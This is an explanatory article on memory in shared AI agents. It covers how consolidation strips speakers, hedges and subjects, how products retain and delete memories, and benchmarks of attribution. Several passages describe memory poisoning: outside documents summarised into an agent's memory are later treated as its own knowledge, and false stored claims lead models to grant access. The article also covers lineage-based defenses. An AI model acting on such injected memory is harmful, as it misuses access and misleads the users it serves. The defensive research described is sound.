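The opposite case, one person with several accounts, is less harmful. As of June 2026, GitHub stored each Copilot preference under the organisation that paid for the user's licence. If Bob has one licence from his employer and pays for another himself, Copilot won't use his work preferences under his personal licence. It may have to learn them again, but it won't attribute them to anyone else.

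When an account is known to be shared, an application can reduce the damage by offering separate profiles within it, as Voice Match does for a device, or by asking who is speaking before it stores a preference. If neither is practical, it could treat the account as it would a small team's, keeping facts but storing each preference only with the name of the person who expressed it. If the application has no record that an account is shared, contradictory preferences may be a sign that it is. When messages from one account request annotations on Monday and reject them on Tuesday, one person may have changed their mind or two people may be using the account, so the agent should ask before it overwrites the first note.

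### What isolation costs a team

With strict per-user storage, Bob, Carol and everyone who joins later can't see the database warning. Each of them has to discover the problem again, so the amount of repeated work grows with the team. The extra database calls in the first *Collaborative Memory* test measure that work.

Whether to share a note depends on how likely it is to apply to the next person and what happens if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that it applies, *b* the benefit if it does and *c* the cost if it doesn't. Sharing is worthwhile if

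*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose the database note saves Bob 20 minutes if it is still true and wastes one minute if it isn't. It is then worth sharing if there is more than about a 5% chance that it is true. Suppose a correct guess based on the annotation note saves Bob one minute of explanation, and a wrong one takes him five minutes to correct. That note is worth sharing only if there is more than an 83% chance that Bob agrees with Alice, and her taste alone hardly justifies that much confidence. Applying "OK to push straight to the main branch" to Bob could cause so much damage that no realistic probability would justify it.

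This supports the usual division into shared facts and private preferences. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, that division also did better than a version that retrieved other users' preferences. It is hardest to apply to a module's local customs, such as the helpers without annotations. One solution is to store both a repository fact, worded as a description, and a private preference under Alice's name. The agent can then tell Bob about the module's custom without claiming that he prefers it.

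### Deleting a record of who said what

Recording authors and subjects also creates a file on each colleague. When Anthropic announced Claude's shared memory, it gave the example of Cowork drafting an update for the user's manager, already knowing "how she likes updates written". The manager is the subject of that memory, but it belongs to her employee's account. She can't see, correct or delete it, and she may not know it exists. Bob is in the same position if the docstring note is stored under Alice's account.

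Employers may also have access to a person's memories. On Copilot's business plans, as of June 2026, administrators could view, export and delete individual users' preferences. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, as of late November 2026, owners couldn't view or edit a member's individual memories, but data exports included memory entries. An exported entry such as "Needs long explanations of database code" might embarrass Bob.

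Deleting a chat often doesn't delete the memories saved from it. As of late October 2026, to remove a saved memory completely, a ChatGPT user had to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other copies, and OpenAI could keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Claude also kept memory entries after the user deleted the conversation that produced them. Anthropic's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still had in August 2026, instead removed deleted conversations from the summary. In a memory store shared by Alice and Bob, that rule could remove a warning useful to Bob because Alice had deleted the chat it came from.

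In a shared memory, one person's deletion may have little effect. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* stated that Claude Tag's session transcripts contain the Slack messages that Claude saw and who sent them. If someone deletes a message in Slack, the transcript keeps it, and if they edit one, the transcript keeps both versions. Their messages remain even after their employer deactivates their Slack account. If someone tells Claude to forget a channel note, Claude stops reading it, but Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the memory until someone deletes the data for the whole channel or workspace. During the beta, there was no automatic time limit on retention.

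If a memory store doesn't record authors and subjects, an application can't find all of Bob's notes when he asks for their removal. A search for "Bob" would miss a note like "Prefers type annotations on every function". Records of origin make selective deletion possible. With Zep, for example, an application can trace a derived fact to the items it came from and delete those items.

One compromise is to give each person a random identifier, store it with their notes, and keep the list that links identifiers to names separately, with tighter access. When Bob leaves, the team can delete his private preferences and his line in that list. The facts he contributed can stay, and an agent can still link them to one person. In a team of three, though, Alice and Carol will easily guess that the person was Bob.

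## What happens to authorship when memories are summarised and merged?

To save space, many memory systems consolidate conversations and older entries by rewriting them into shorter statements. Even when a note starts with the right author, subject and scope, this rewriting can remove the details that show whose evidence it was.

Suppose that in May Alice told the agent, "I might prefer short functions in this module. Let me think about it." Three rounds of consolidation could change her remark like this:

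| Stage | Stored text | What the rewrite dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's message, 12 May | "I might prefer short functions in this module. Let me think about it." | |
| Note after the session | "Alice said she might prefer short functions." | The date, the module and her plan to think about it |
| Weekly summary | "Alice prefers short functions." | The speaker and the hedge |
| Merged profile | "Prefers short functions." | The subject |

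No single rewrite looks like a serious error, but in September Bob's session may retrieve the last line and split his spreadsheet export into a dozen small functions. Nobody can recover the original remark from that line, because several different remarks could have led to it. Bob might have guessed at Alice's taste, Carol might have described her own, or Alice might have mentioned a habit from an old job.

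The subject and dates survive if the store keeps them in separate fields, as in the minimal record for a memory entry, and the program copies them to each new entry. That record has no field for how sure Alice was, so her "might" exists only in the wording, and the next summary can remove it.

The author missing from a memory may also be someone the user has never heard from. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how text that a personal agent reads in the background, such as email or news feeds, can enter its memory without a source and later appear to be the agent's own knowledge.

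### Casual remarks that become facts

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tests what memory systems do to casual remarks and how agents treat the result. In the main task, an agent controls access to a company's resources and can grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. A fictional employee, also called Alice, has "viewer" clearance, but the agent's memory contains a claim that she is an "admin".

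Kwon first gave three memory stores messages that mentioned Alice's promotion. Mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract facts from messages, and the third store kept each message word for word. One message mentioned that "Alice made admin last Friday" amid small talk about a coffee machine, and Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Mem0 and LangMem both turned the claim into a standalone fact in all ten runs of the main test and for all five wordings in a second test, while the verbatim store never did.

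The five published wordings of these remarks are casual rather than uncertain, although Kwon describes them as hedged. For example, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" expresses no doubt. The main score also depended on whether the stored text still had a word such as "said" or "noted". The result is therefore better evidence that the products drop the speaker than that they drop words such as "might". A smaller test of Zep used real hedges and tried each wording with twelve names. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into an unqualified fact, but it did so with 11 of the 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to somebody.

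*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tests whether agents save a user's claim and reuse it in later chats. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after researchers edited the notes.

Kwon then put the false claim directly into the prompts of five models, in seven wordings. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

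| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "A user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
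| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible figure with this mix of requests was 81%, so every model followed the flat statement completely. Naming a source made little difference except to Haiku, but most hedges made a large difference. Kwon also reversed the error, so that the memory gave a real admin the clearance of a viewer. All three models in that test denied her legitimate requests, which suggests that the models weren't simply biased towards granting access.

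Four of the five models treated claims hedged with "reportedly" exactly like flat statements. These models are now several generations old. GPT-5.4, the strongest model that Kwon added, wrongly granted only 5% of requests after claims worded as rumours or in similar ways, so newer models may handle hedges better.

The attributions in this test didn't name a particular person. An agent can't tell from "a user states" whether the claim concerns the person it is serving, so Kwon's results don't show whether an agent would keep Alice's preferences separate from Bob's, though other experiments address that question.

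A true remark can cause the same problem once it is out of date. In another test, Alice had been an admin but later lost the role. When she lost it in the same conversation, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened somewhere the memory system had no access to, the old fact stayed in the notes, and the model wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's notes and 75% with LangMem's.

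Warnings worked poorly. An "unverified" tag beside the claim helped some models and had no effect on others. An instruction to distrust the memory prevented wrong grants, but the agent then escalated every request, even when the memory was right. A second source worked much better. When the agent could also see a company directory with the correct clearance, all three models tested made the right decision in all 30 cases, without escalating any. For coding preferences, the second source could be a settings file or the user's answer to a question.

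These scenarios are small and constructed, and the directory was always right. The percentages describe sets of 16 to 72 decisions, so they don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Nearly all the detailed tests concern access control. A smaller test, in which an agent approved spending from a budget, gave the same result for named sources, but hedges had less effect.

### Temporary facts that look permanent

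Summarising can also remove a hedge carried by the form of a verb. Someone who says "I am working at Corvida" may be describing a temporary job, and the note "The user works at Corvida" loses that hint. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of statements that differed only in the form of the verb and asked them to write memory notes. In 210 of 381 pairs, the three main models changed "is working" to "works" and left the other statement unchanged, and they never did the reverse. The same loss appeared in all 11 models tested, and in Mem0, Graphiti and Letta.

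Mem0 also dropped more explicit signs that a statement was temporary. Of 128 notes for each phrase, 91 lost "for now" and 104 lost "at the moment", though a date usually remained. A date shows how old a fact is but not whether the speaker expected it to last. If Alice says "I'm leaving out annotations while we prototype", a dated note that she leaves out annotations will still mislead the agent after the prototype is finished.

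The effect on later decisions varied by model. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap, Kimi K2.6 showed a gap in the opposite direction, and for some models the wording made no difference. Keeping the verb therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, but dropping it removes information that some models use.

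An empty field can also mislead a model. Graphiti has a field for the date a fact stopped being true. When Panthi and colleagues displayed the unset field as "valid until: not set", every model became more confident that temporary facts still held. An application should leave the field out of the prompt when it is empty.

Most of these sentences were synthetic and used invented names. The three main models lost the cue less often on statements from existing chat datasets. When there was no other sign of time, they lost it in roughly a sixth to a third of cases.

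### How merging makes it worse

A merging program often finds entries that seem to be about the same thing by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Hedges barely affect these comparisons. Kwon measured how similar several sentences were to "Alice's clearance is admin", on a scale where identical texts score 1. A confident paraphrase scored 0.90 and a version with "probably" scored 0.91. The program could easily merge Alice's "might prefer" with someone else's "prefers" and keep the firmer wording.

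If a memory doesn't name its subject (the person whose preference it records), merging can also make two people's preferences look like one person's change of mind. For example, if Alice's April note against type annotations and Bob's August note in favour of them don't include their names, the program may delete the older note as outdated, even though the two don't conflict. A program should never merge preferences that have different subjects, and it should leave a preference alone if the subject is unknown.

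Merging can also make one remark look like two. The note from Alice's May session and the weekly summary both support "Prefers short functions", but they come from the same message. A program that counts entries will treat them as two pieces of evidence unless it can trace both back to that message.

Repeated rewriting lets these errors build up. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports on agents that store lessons from past tasks. In one test, accuracy was 43.2% when the agent kept rewriting its memory, 50.0% when it only added entries, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records of its attempts. Long inputs are another risk. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) reports that when conversations were joined before being summarised, the memory system dropped more of the evidence needed for later questions as the input grew.

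### What a signature proves and what lineage adds

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a memory system that records the lineage of every entry, meaning the chain of earlier items behind it. Each entry contains its text, its writer, the time, a trust level, and a list of parent entries with a weight for each link. It also contains hashes of the original data and of the prompt, so a program can check whether either has changed. The writer signs the record with a private cryptographic key. A separate log accepts only additions, so even a deletion is recorded.

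The agent's signature on "Prefers short functions" proves that the agent wrote those words and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show whose preference this is or how sure the person was. A reader can find that out by following the lineage links from the profile back to the weekly summary, the first note and Alice's message.

Ouyang and Hou designed the system for a security problem. An agent may read a stranger's document, summarise it and save the summary under its own valid signature. In a later session, the agent sees only the summary and may treat the stranger's instructions as its own knowledge. In a simulation with three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one and the full system stopped all three. The full system could still identify the summary as coming from an outside document, so it blocked sensitive actions based on the summary but let the agent use it to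 answer harmless questions.

The system has four trust levels: 0 for trusted entries, 1 for entries derived from trusted ones, 2 for entries derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external material. A new entry *c* takes the highest number among its strongly linked parents:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

Here *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight of the link from parent *p*, between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If no link is above the threshold, the entry counts as trusted.

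The simplest way to set the weights is to give everything in the prompt a weight of 1. This always preserves the label, but also spreads it to entries that the outside material didn't influence. Alternatively, a second model can estimate how much each parent influenced the new text. Ouyang and Hou worked through a case in which these estimates shrink as an agent summarises its own summaries. The first link has a weight of 0.9, and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before it.

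| Rewrite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link weight | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 |
| Untrusted label, threshold 0.30 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Untrusted label, threshold 0.50 | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |

With a threshold of 0.30, the label disappears at the fifth rewrite because 0.216 is below the threshold. The system then treats the entry as fully trusted, and later strong links can't restore the label because they only pass on what the parent has. Keeping the label through five rewrites would require a threshold below 0.216. Operators can also make the system treat entries without a strong parent as untrusted, but this causes more false alarms.

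The weights in this example came from a script, so a real model's estimates might fall faster, more slowly or unevenly. The system also can't pass on a parent's label if the record omits that parent. Tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3 Codex took the unsafe action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with it.

A weight for a whole entry can also hide the source of a single sentence. If a summary condenses thirty messages, Alice's message may get a low weight even though the only sentence about functions came from her. Storing each remark as its own short note avoids this.

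Among honest colleagues, "untrusted" is the wrong label for Alice. The team would rather pass on her name, but names can't be ranked, so each entry would have to inherit the names behind all its parents. If everything in the prompt counts as a parent, that list soon includes the whole team. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, counted the original messages behind each stored statement. The average was 181.5 when a model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8 when it worked on four messages at a time without reading earlier summaries, which is few enough for the names to be informative.

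### Notes with links to their evidence

Lineage is also useful to the agent itself, which can open the source of a note before relying on it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built this into WikiTrace, a memory for lessons from earlier tasks. It has three linked layers:

- An insight is a short lesson, with the conditions for using it, the run it came from and whether that run succeeded.
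- A compilation is a model's explanation of why the run succeeded or failed.
- The raw run contains the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, unchanged.

The system extracts at most three insights from each run and never merges or edits them, so every insight has exactly one source. A new task starts with all the insights in the prompt. The agent has instructions to open an insight's source if the insight lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed run, and to reopen it whenever an action fails.

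Lee and colleagues first looked at how memory does harm. They collected 355 failures from five memory systems on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run without memory. In 184 cases (52%), it traced the failure to something in memory that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 of these cases and didn't fit the task in 41. In the other 73, the agent misused a valid lesson or overlooked a better one. The remaining 171 failures had no visible link to memory.

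They then tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household tasks in a text-based world, customer service and using everyday apps. "Tasks broken" is the share of tasks that the agent usually solved without memory but failed in the test.

| | Average score | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Insights only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Insights with links to sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

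The 9.7% figure comes from rerunning the agent without memory, so it reflects chance variation between runs. Links raised the score by 3.2 points over insights alone and increased the cost of each task by 17%. Wrong or unsuitable lessons caused 13 failures with links and 26 without.

Some of the gain may not come from reading the sources. In the text-based worlds, the agent also beat the insights-only version in runs where it opened no sources. It reported using fewer insights in those runs, so the instruction to check them may have made it more selective. Its lead was larger when it opened a source, but it chose when to open one, so the two sets of runs differ in other ways.

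These tasks had right answers, and a past run often contains evidence for or against a lesson. An agent in Bob's session can learn from Alice's message that she was undecided, but not what Bob likes. Lee and colleagues point out that a link lets an agent check an insight but doesn't verify it.

### Ways to store Alice's remark

A store could keep the May remark in several forms:

| Method | What Bob's session would receive |
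|---|---|
| Free-text summary | Prefers short functions. |
| Verbatim storage | Alice, 12 May: "I might prefer short functions in this module. Let me think about it." |
| Quotation with summary | Alice may prefer short functions in the export module ("I might prefer short functions", 12 May). |
| Summary with source link | Alice may prefer short functions in the export module (12 May session, message 6). |

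Storing messages verbatim loses nothing, but it uses the most prompt space and may expose parts of a message that Bob has no reason to see. It also leaves all the interpretation to the model. In Kwon's test, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became cautious when given the original remark. The other four models granted as many requests as they did with the rewritten fact. However, the remark in that test was only casual, and Alice's "might" is a clearer signal.

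Storing a quotation beside a short summary keeps the most important words with less overhead. Panthi and colleagues had a model store 120 facts both as free text and as a record with the user's words, a short summary, the grammatical form and the date. The free text lost the "is working" form in 99 cases, but every record kept the user's words. GLM-5.2's responses mostly did not reflect the difference between temporary and permanent wordings when it read the free text, but did so again when it read the records. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) similarly stores verbatim evidence from group conversations beside summaries for each person and for the group. It assumes that the speakers have already been identified.

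Asking the model to summarise more carefully is less dependable than having a program copy quotations, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Kwon's instruction to preserve hedges and attributions cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and left confident statements intact. But when Panthi and colleagues asked models to preserve tense, the problem disappeared for two models and got worse for two others.

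A source link takes only a few words, but like any source pointer, it doesn't work if the source has been deleted or the agent can't access it. The agent may also not open the link. A quotation still helps in these cases because the key words are already in the note.

None of these forms updates automatically. If Alice decides in July that she likes long functions, the application has to find everything that came from her May remark. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that recording each entry's source and date allows an erasure request to reach the summaries as well as the original. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that learn skills from their own past work. Removing harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, but also removing every skill derived from them recovered more.

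Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, and a model copied 60 of them word for word into its summaries. Deleting the original messages didn't remove those copies. The researchers also found that Mem0's change history keeps the text of deleted memories.

Their system, LinEra, encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of its parents. Destroying the key of one message makes everything derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. To be safe, it counts everything the model saw as a parent, so it also destroys entries that the message never influenced. If a random share *p* of messages disappears, an entry whose writer saw *f* messages survives with a probability of about

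(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of messages are deleted, an entry based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the entries written from whole sessions but only 3.8% of those written from four messages at a time.

The system can then regenerate the lost entries from the surviving messages. With whole-session summaries, the score for answering questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after the entries were regenerated. The model has less to redo when the inputs are short. In a test on two conversations, it had to redo 26 of 38 sessions, compared with 8 of 214 four-message windows.

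The new summary has to be generated from the original messages, because an older summary may still contain the error. Recomputing also keeps facts that other messages support. If Carol had independently written that the team wants short functions in this module, her message would still produce that note after Alice deleted hers.

It makes sense for a shared coding agent to store each remark as a separate short note with Alice's words, her name, the date and a link. The application can then treat every profile and weekly summary as temporary. When Alice decides in July, it can discard them and write new ones from the notes.

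## Can agents tell who said what?

Storing a remark with its speaker's name helps only if the name is right. An agent can get the name wrong even when it talks with only one person. Suppose the agent suggests splitting the code for Bob's spreadsheet export into small functions, and Bob changes the subject without answering. If the agent later remembers the suggestion as Bob's request, it will treat its own idea as evidence of his preferences.

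### The user's words and the model's own

In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or imagination. Researchers have linked failures of this ability to hallucinations, delusions and confabulation.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a psychological test of this ability for language models. In some trials, the model saw a pair of words and repeated the second. In others, it saw only the first word and made up the second. It then had to decide whether the second word came from the user or from itself. The researchers tested six open-weight models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, plus Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

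When asked right after each pair, every model identified its own words every time. Accuracy on the user's words varied more, and miscopying the word was the best predictor of a mistake.

The results reversed when the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering the questions about them. On average, the models now identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, and they attributed the other 62% to the user. They could tell the two apart a little, but mostly they leaned towards answering "the user".

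Telling the models after each answer whether they were right closed this gap, but only because accuracy on the user's words fell as accuracy on their own rose. Both ended at about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the delayed test, the models' confidence was also almost unrelated to whether they were right, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have caught the mistakes.

People make a similar mistake with word pairs, often remembering a word they imagined as one they saw. Ranjan and colleagues took this finding from an earlier study and compared it with the models' results only in general terms, so their work doesn't show whether models are better or worse at this than people. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

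An application does not have to rely on the model to identify who said what, because the chat log records who produced each message. If consolidation removes that information, the model has to infer it and may do so incorrectly.

### Speaker and subject

In a group, the speaker is often not the subject, as when Alice passed on Bob's wish for docstrings. Suppose she also writes in the team chat, "Bob dislikes meetings." What an agent later believes depends on which of their names the store keeps:

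| What the store keeps | Possible memory entry | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker only | "Alice: dislikes meetings" | Alice dislikes meetings |
| Subject only | "Bob dislikes meetings" | Bob said so himself |
| Neither | "The team dislikes meetings" | Everyone agrees |
| Both | "Alice says that Bob dislikes meetings" | Bob may dislike meetings, and it could ask him |

A group summary can also create a false consensus gradually. Suppose Alice suggests cancelling the Monday meeting, Carol agrees, and Bob writes, "I'd miss it, but fine." The summary "The team cancelled the Monday meeting" is accurate but omits Bob's reluctance. If a later summary rewrites this as "The team prefers not to meet", it is wrong about Bob, and nothing in the text shows that he was reluctant.

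*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tests whether memory systems keep these distinctions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 348 chat sessions for 43 invented groups of friends, relatives, neighbours and hobbyists, with 4 to 30 members each. The 1,031 questions ask, for example, who held a certain view, who disagreed with a decision, and what one member knew about another. Owolabi compared four memory systems with two simpler methods that keep the original messages, and also built a variant, Subject-Mem, which stores each extracted fact under the person it describes. The scores below are out of 100.

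| | Who held this view? | What did one member know about another? | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Cognee | 25–46 | 5–10 | 12–18 |
| Subject-Mem | 78 | 24 | 32 |
| Search over the original messages | 82 | 21 | 35 |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 75 | 31 | 37 |

Storing facts by subject made a large difference to the first kind of question, but so did keeping the messages with their speakers' names. The first column also doesn't really test whether a system can separate speaker from subject. In the published example, the question is who thinks careful intention matters more in photography than the number of shots, and whoever expressed that view is both its speaker and its subject. The questions in the second column are closer to "Alice says Bob dislikes meetings", and every method did badly on them.

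Another variant kept an explicit record of who dissented from each group decision. It scored 70 on questions about group decisions, compared with 57 to 62 for the four memory systems. On questions about whether a group's norm applied to a particular member, it scored 46, compared with 44 for the best of the four.

The overall scores are low partly because the model that answered the questions, GPT-4o mini, was weak. Owolabi chose it because a stronger model might compensate for bad notes and hide the problem. With GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, the four memory systems scored higher or lower depending on the setup, but always scored below the methods that keep the original messages.

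### Following people from one chat to another

Evidence about one person may also be spread over several chats. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, EverMemBench, which simulates a year of work at a company with 170 employees and five projects. Each project has several group chats and more than 10,000 messages. Some of the benchmark's 2,400 questions are about a single fact, while others require the agent to follow someone's work, for example by identifying who owned one task and then finding what that person did next.

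With a project's whole history in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash answered 97.7% of single-fact questions but only 26.5% of questions that follow a person's work. When the researchers gave it just the relevant messages, it answered 88.4% of the questions about a person's work. The abstract reports the 26% figure for this easier condition, but the results tables show it for the full history. Averaged over all systems and question types, accuracy fell from 54.5% when the evidence was in one group to 33.6% when it was spread across two and 19.7% across three.

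The researchers attribute this mainly to the difficulty of tracking who said what across groups. However, supplying the right messages removes both the search and most of the attribution, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) similarly warns that EverMemBench's combined scores mix direct retrieval with reasoning across messages, applying rules and imitating a person's style.

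Counting messages is a poor way to decide whose view matters, as one question type shows. A team needs to add a field to a shared data format, and the agent has to work out who should own the change. One developer has written more than thirty messages about the format but only uses it. The change belongs to another developer, who has written about ten messages but defined the format. Similarly, Carol may write most of the messages about the invoice export in Alice's team, even though Alice is responsible for it.

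### When the answer depends on who is asking

The answer to "What did I say I needed from Finance?" depends on who is asking. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems take this into account by attaching every question to a particular asker.

The dataset has 30,000 generated messages for each of four industries, with 6 to 18 participants in each. A program first laid out the projects, topics, deadlines and people. For each message, it then picked an author and a place in the discussion, and GPT-5 wrote the text to fit the author's role, expertise and way of speaking. About 60% of the messages were meant to be replies within a thread and 20% to link different projects. The program also specified disagreement in about a quarter of the replies, mistakes in about 5% of the messages, and occasional reversals of earlier decisions.

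Two of the six question types depend most directly on who is asking. One type uses "I" or "my" without a name. The other uses a word that means different things to different people, such as "token", which is a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs systems. The other four types cover chains of evidence, changed decisions, dates, and facts that the conversation never mentions.

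The compared systems include BM25, a decades-old search method that ranks messages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| System | All questions | "I" and "my" | Ambiguous terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 46.0 | 40.8 | 37.7 |
| BM25 | 43.2 | 40.8 | 14.2 |
| HippoRAG | 39.7 | 42.9 | 30.2 |
| Search by embeddings | 38.0 | 46.9 | 21.7 |
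| A-Mem | 35.1 | 46.9 | 26.4 |
| MemGPT | 28.2 | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Mem0 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 11.3 |
| GraphRAG | 20.6 | 14.3 | 19.8 |

BM25 beat four of the five agent memory systems, and building its index cost practically nothing. Hindsight, the only one to beat it, cost an average of $32 per industry in model calls. The percentages in the middle column are imprecise because they come from 49 questions, and a gap of six points is a difference of only three questions.

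Yang and colleagues trace one question through all eight systems. A compliance officer, identified in the dataset only by a user number, asks whom to bring into agreement on formatting rules. The officer's own earlier message contains the answer, Finance and Data Engineering.

- BM25 found her message and answered correctly.
- Hindsight had rewritten the message, but its note still named her, her request and the two teams, so it also answered correctly.
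- Mem0 had reduced several messages to the phrase "Phase is Risk: Formatting Inconsistencies". The model guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams".
- A-Mem returned three messages on the same topic by a data analyst who had written more about it, and the model gave no answer.
- HippoRAG found similar requests by other people, and the model combined their lists into one that was too long.

HippoRAG's mistake resembles the false consensus in a group summary. Each name on the list came from a real request, but no single person had asked for all of them.

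The absolute scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept a question only if a retrieval system had already failed to answer it. This makes BM25's result more impressive, since the selection worked against methods like it. In most cases the systems failed because they didn't find the right message. The exception was questions about ambiguous terms, which the model usually answered wrongly even when the system found the right message.

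Later tests in *SpeakerMem-R1* make it less likely that the memory systems did poorly because a weak model, GPT-4o mini, wrote their notes. These tests used the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. BM25 scored 44.6% on GroupMemBench, while Mem0, A-Mem and HippoRAG scored between 21.6% and 27.1%.

### Keeping speaker and subject in separate fields

SpeakerMem-R1 keeps the original messages alongside its notes about each person and the group. Each note has a "source" field for whoever supplied the information and an "owner" field for its subject, which can be a person or the whole group. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. Each note links to the messages it is based on. When a view changes, SpeakerMem-R1 adds a new note and keeps the old one.

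When a question concerns the whole group, the system looks up each member separately. If it finds no opinion from Bob, it leaves his entry explicitly blank, so the model needn't treat his silence as agreement.

The system can still create a false consensus when it writes a note. Its instructions tell the model to file a statement such as "then it is settled" as a group decision, even if only one person says it. If Alice announces that the meeting is cancelled before Bob has replied, the note will record a group decision. The source field would at least show that Alice made the announcement.

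*SpeakerMem-R1* reports results on three benchmarks. In each cell, the first percentage is with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the second with GPT-5.6-luna.

| | SocialMemBench | GroupMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 69.2 / 64.4 | 47.9 / 42.7 | 61.9 / 60.0 |
| Best of Mem0, A-Mem and HippoRAG | 56.8 / 61.3 | 27.1 / 27.1 | 48.0 / 57.6 |
| BM25 | 28.6 / 30.0 | 44.6 / 46.2 | 52.5 / 56.3 |
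| Whole conversation in the prompt | 69.4 / 71.3 | Too long | Too long |

SpeakerMem-R1 beat the other three memory systems in every test, but with GPT-5.6-luna it led by only two or three points on two of the benchmarks and lost to BM25 on GroupMemBench. When a conversation was short enough to fit in the prompt, reading all of it worked at least as well. The first row slightly overstates performance with DeepSeek because it uses the better of two configurations on each benchmark.

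Scores by question type are more informative about attribution. On SocialMemBench's questions about who held a view, the better DeepSeek configuration scored 90.0%, compared with 73.8% using the whole conversation. But on questions asking for every member's position, it scored only 9.1%, compared with 18.2% using the whole conversation. There were only 22 such questions, and an answer presumably had to cover everyone to count as correct. Still, an agent that can't list each member's position is poorly placed to report that a team agrees.

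None of the published ablations (tests that remove one part of a system) isolates the source and owner fields. Removing the word-for-word messages lowered scores by 15 to 27 points, depending on the benchmark. Removing all the derived notes lowered them by 6 to 14 points, and removing only the notes about people or only those about the group lowered them by 4 to 7. These tests removed the content of the notes along with their fields. Measuring what the fields contribute would require keeping the same notes and deleting only the names of their sources and owners. So the simplest part of the design, keeping the original messages with their speakers' names, has the best support.

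### Recognising speakers by voice

All of these systems receive the speakers' names with the text, but an agent listening in a meeting room first has to work out who is talking. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, VoxPolyBench, with 18.9 hours of computer-generated speech set in meetings, households, cars and sales calls. The same people return over 8 to 12 sessions, and some of the 1,527 questions are about whom a remark was addressed to. The addressee matters because "leave out the annotations" is a request to Bob if Carol says it to him, but not if she says it to the agent.

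The VoxPolyMem system turns each utterance into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. If the voiceprint is similar enough to a stored one, the system assigns the utterance to that speaker. Otherwise, it creates a new speaker. It updates a stored voiceprint only when the match is even closer, so that doubtful matches don't distort it. After each session, it merges speakers that appear to be the same person. A language model later names the speakers based on what people call each other.

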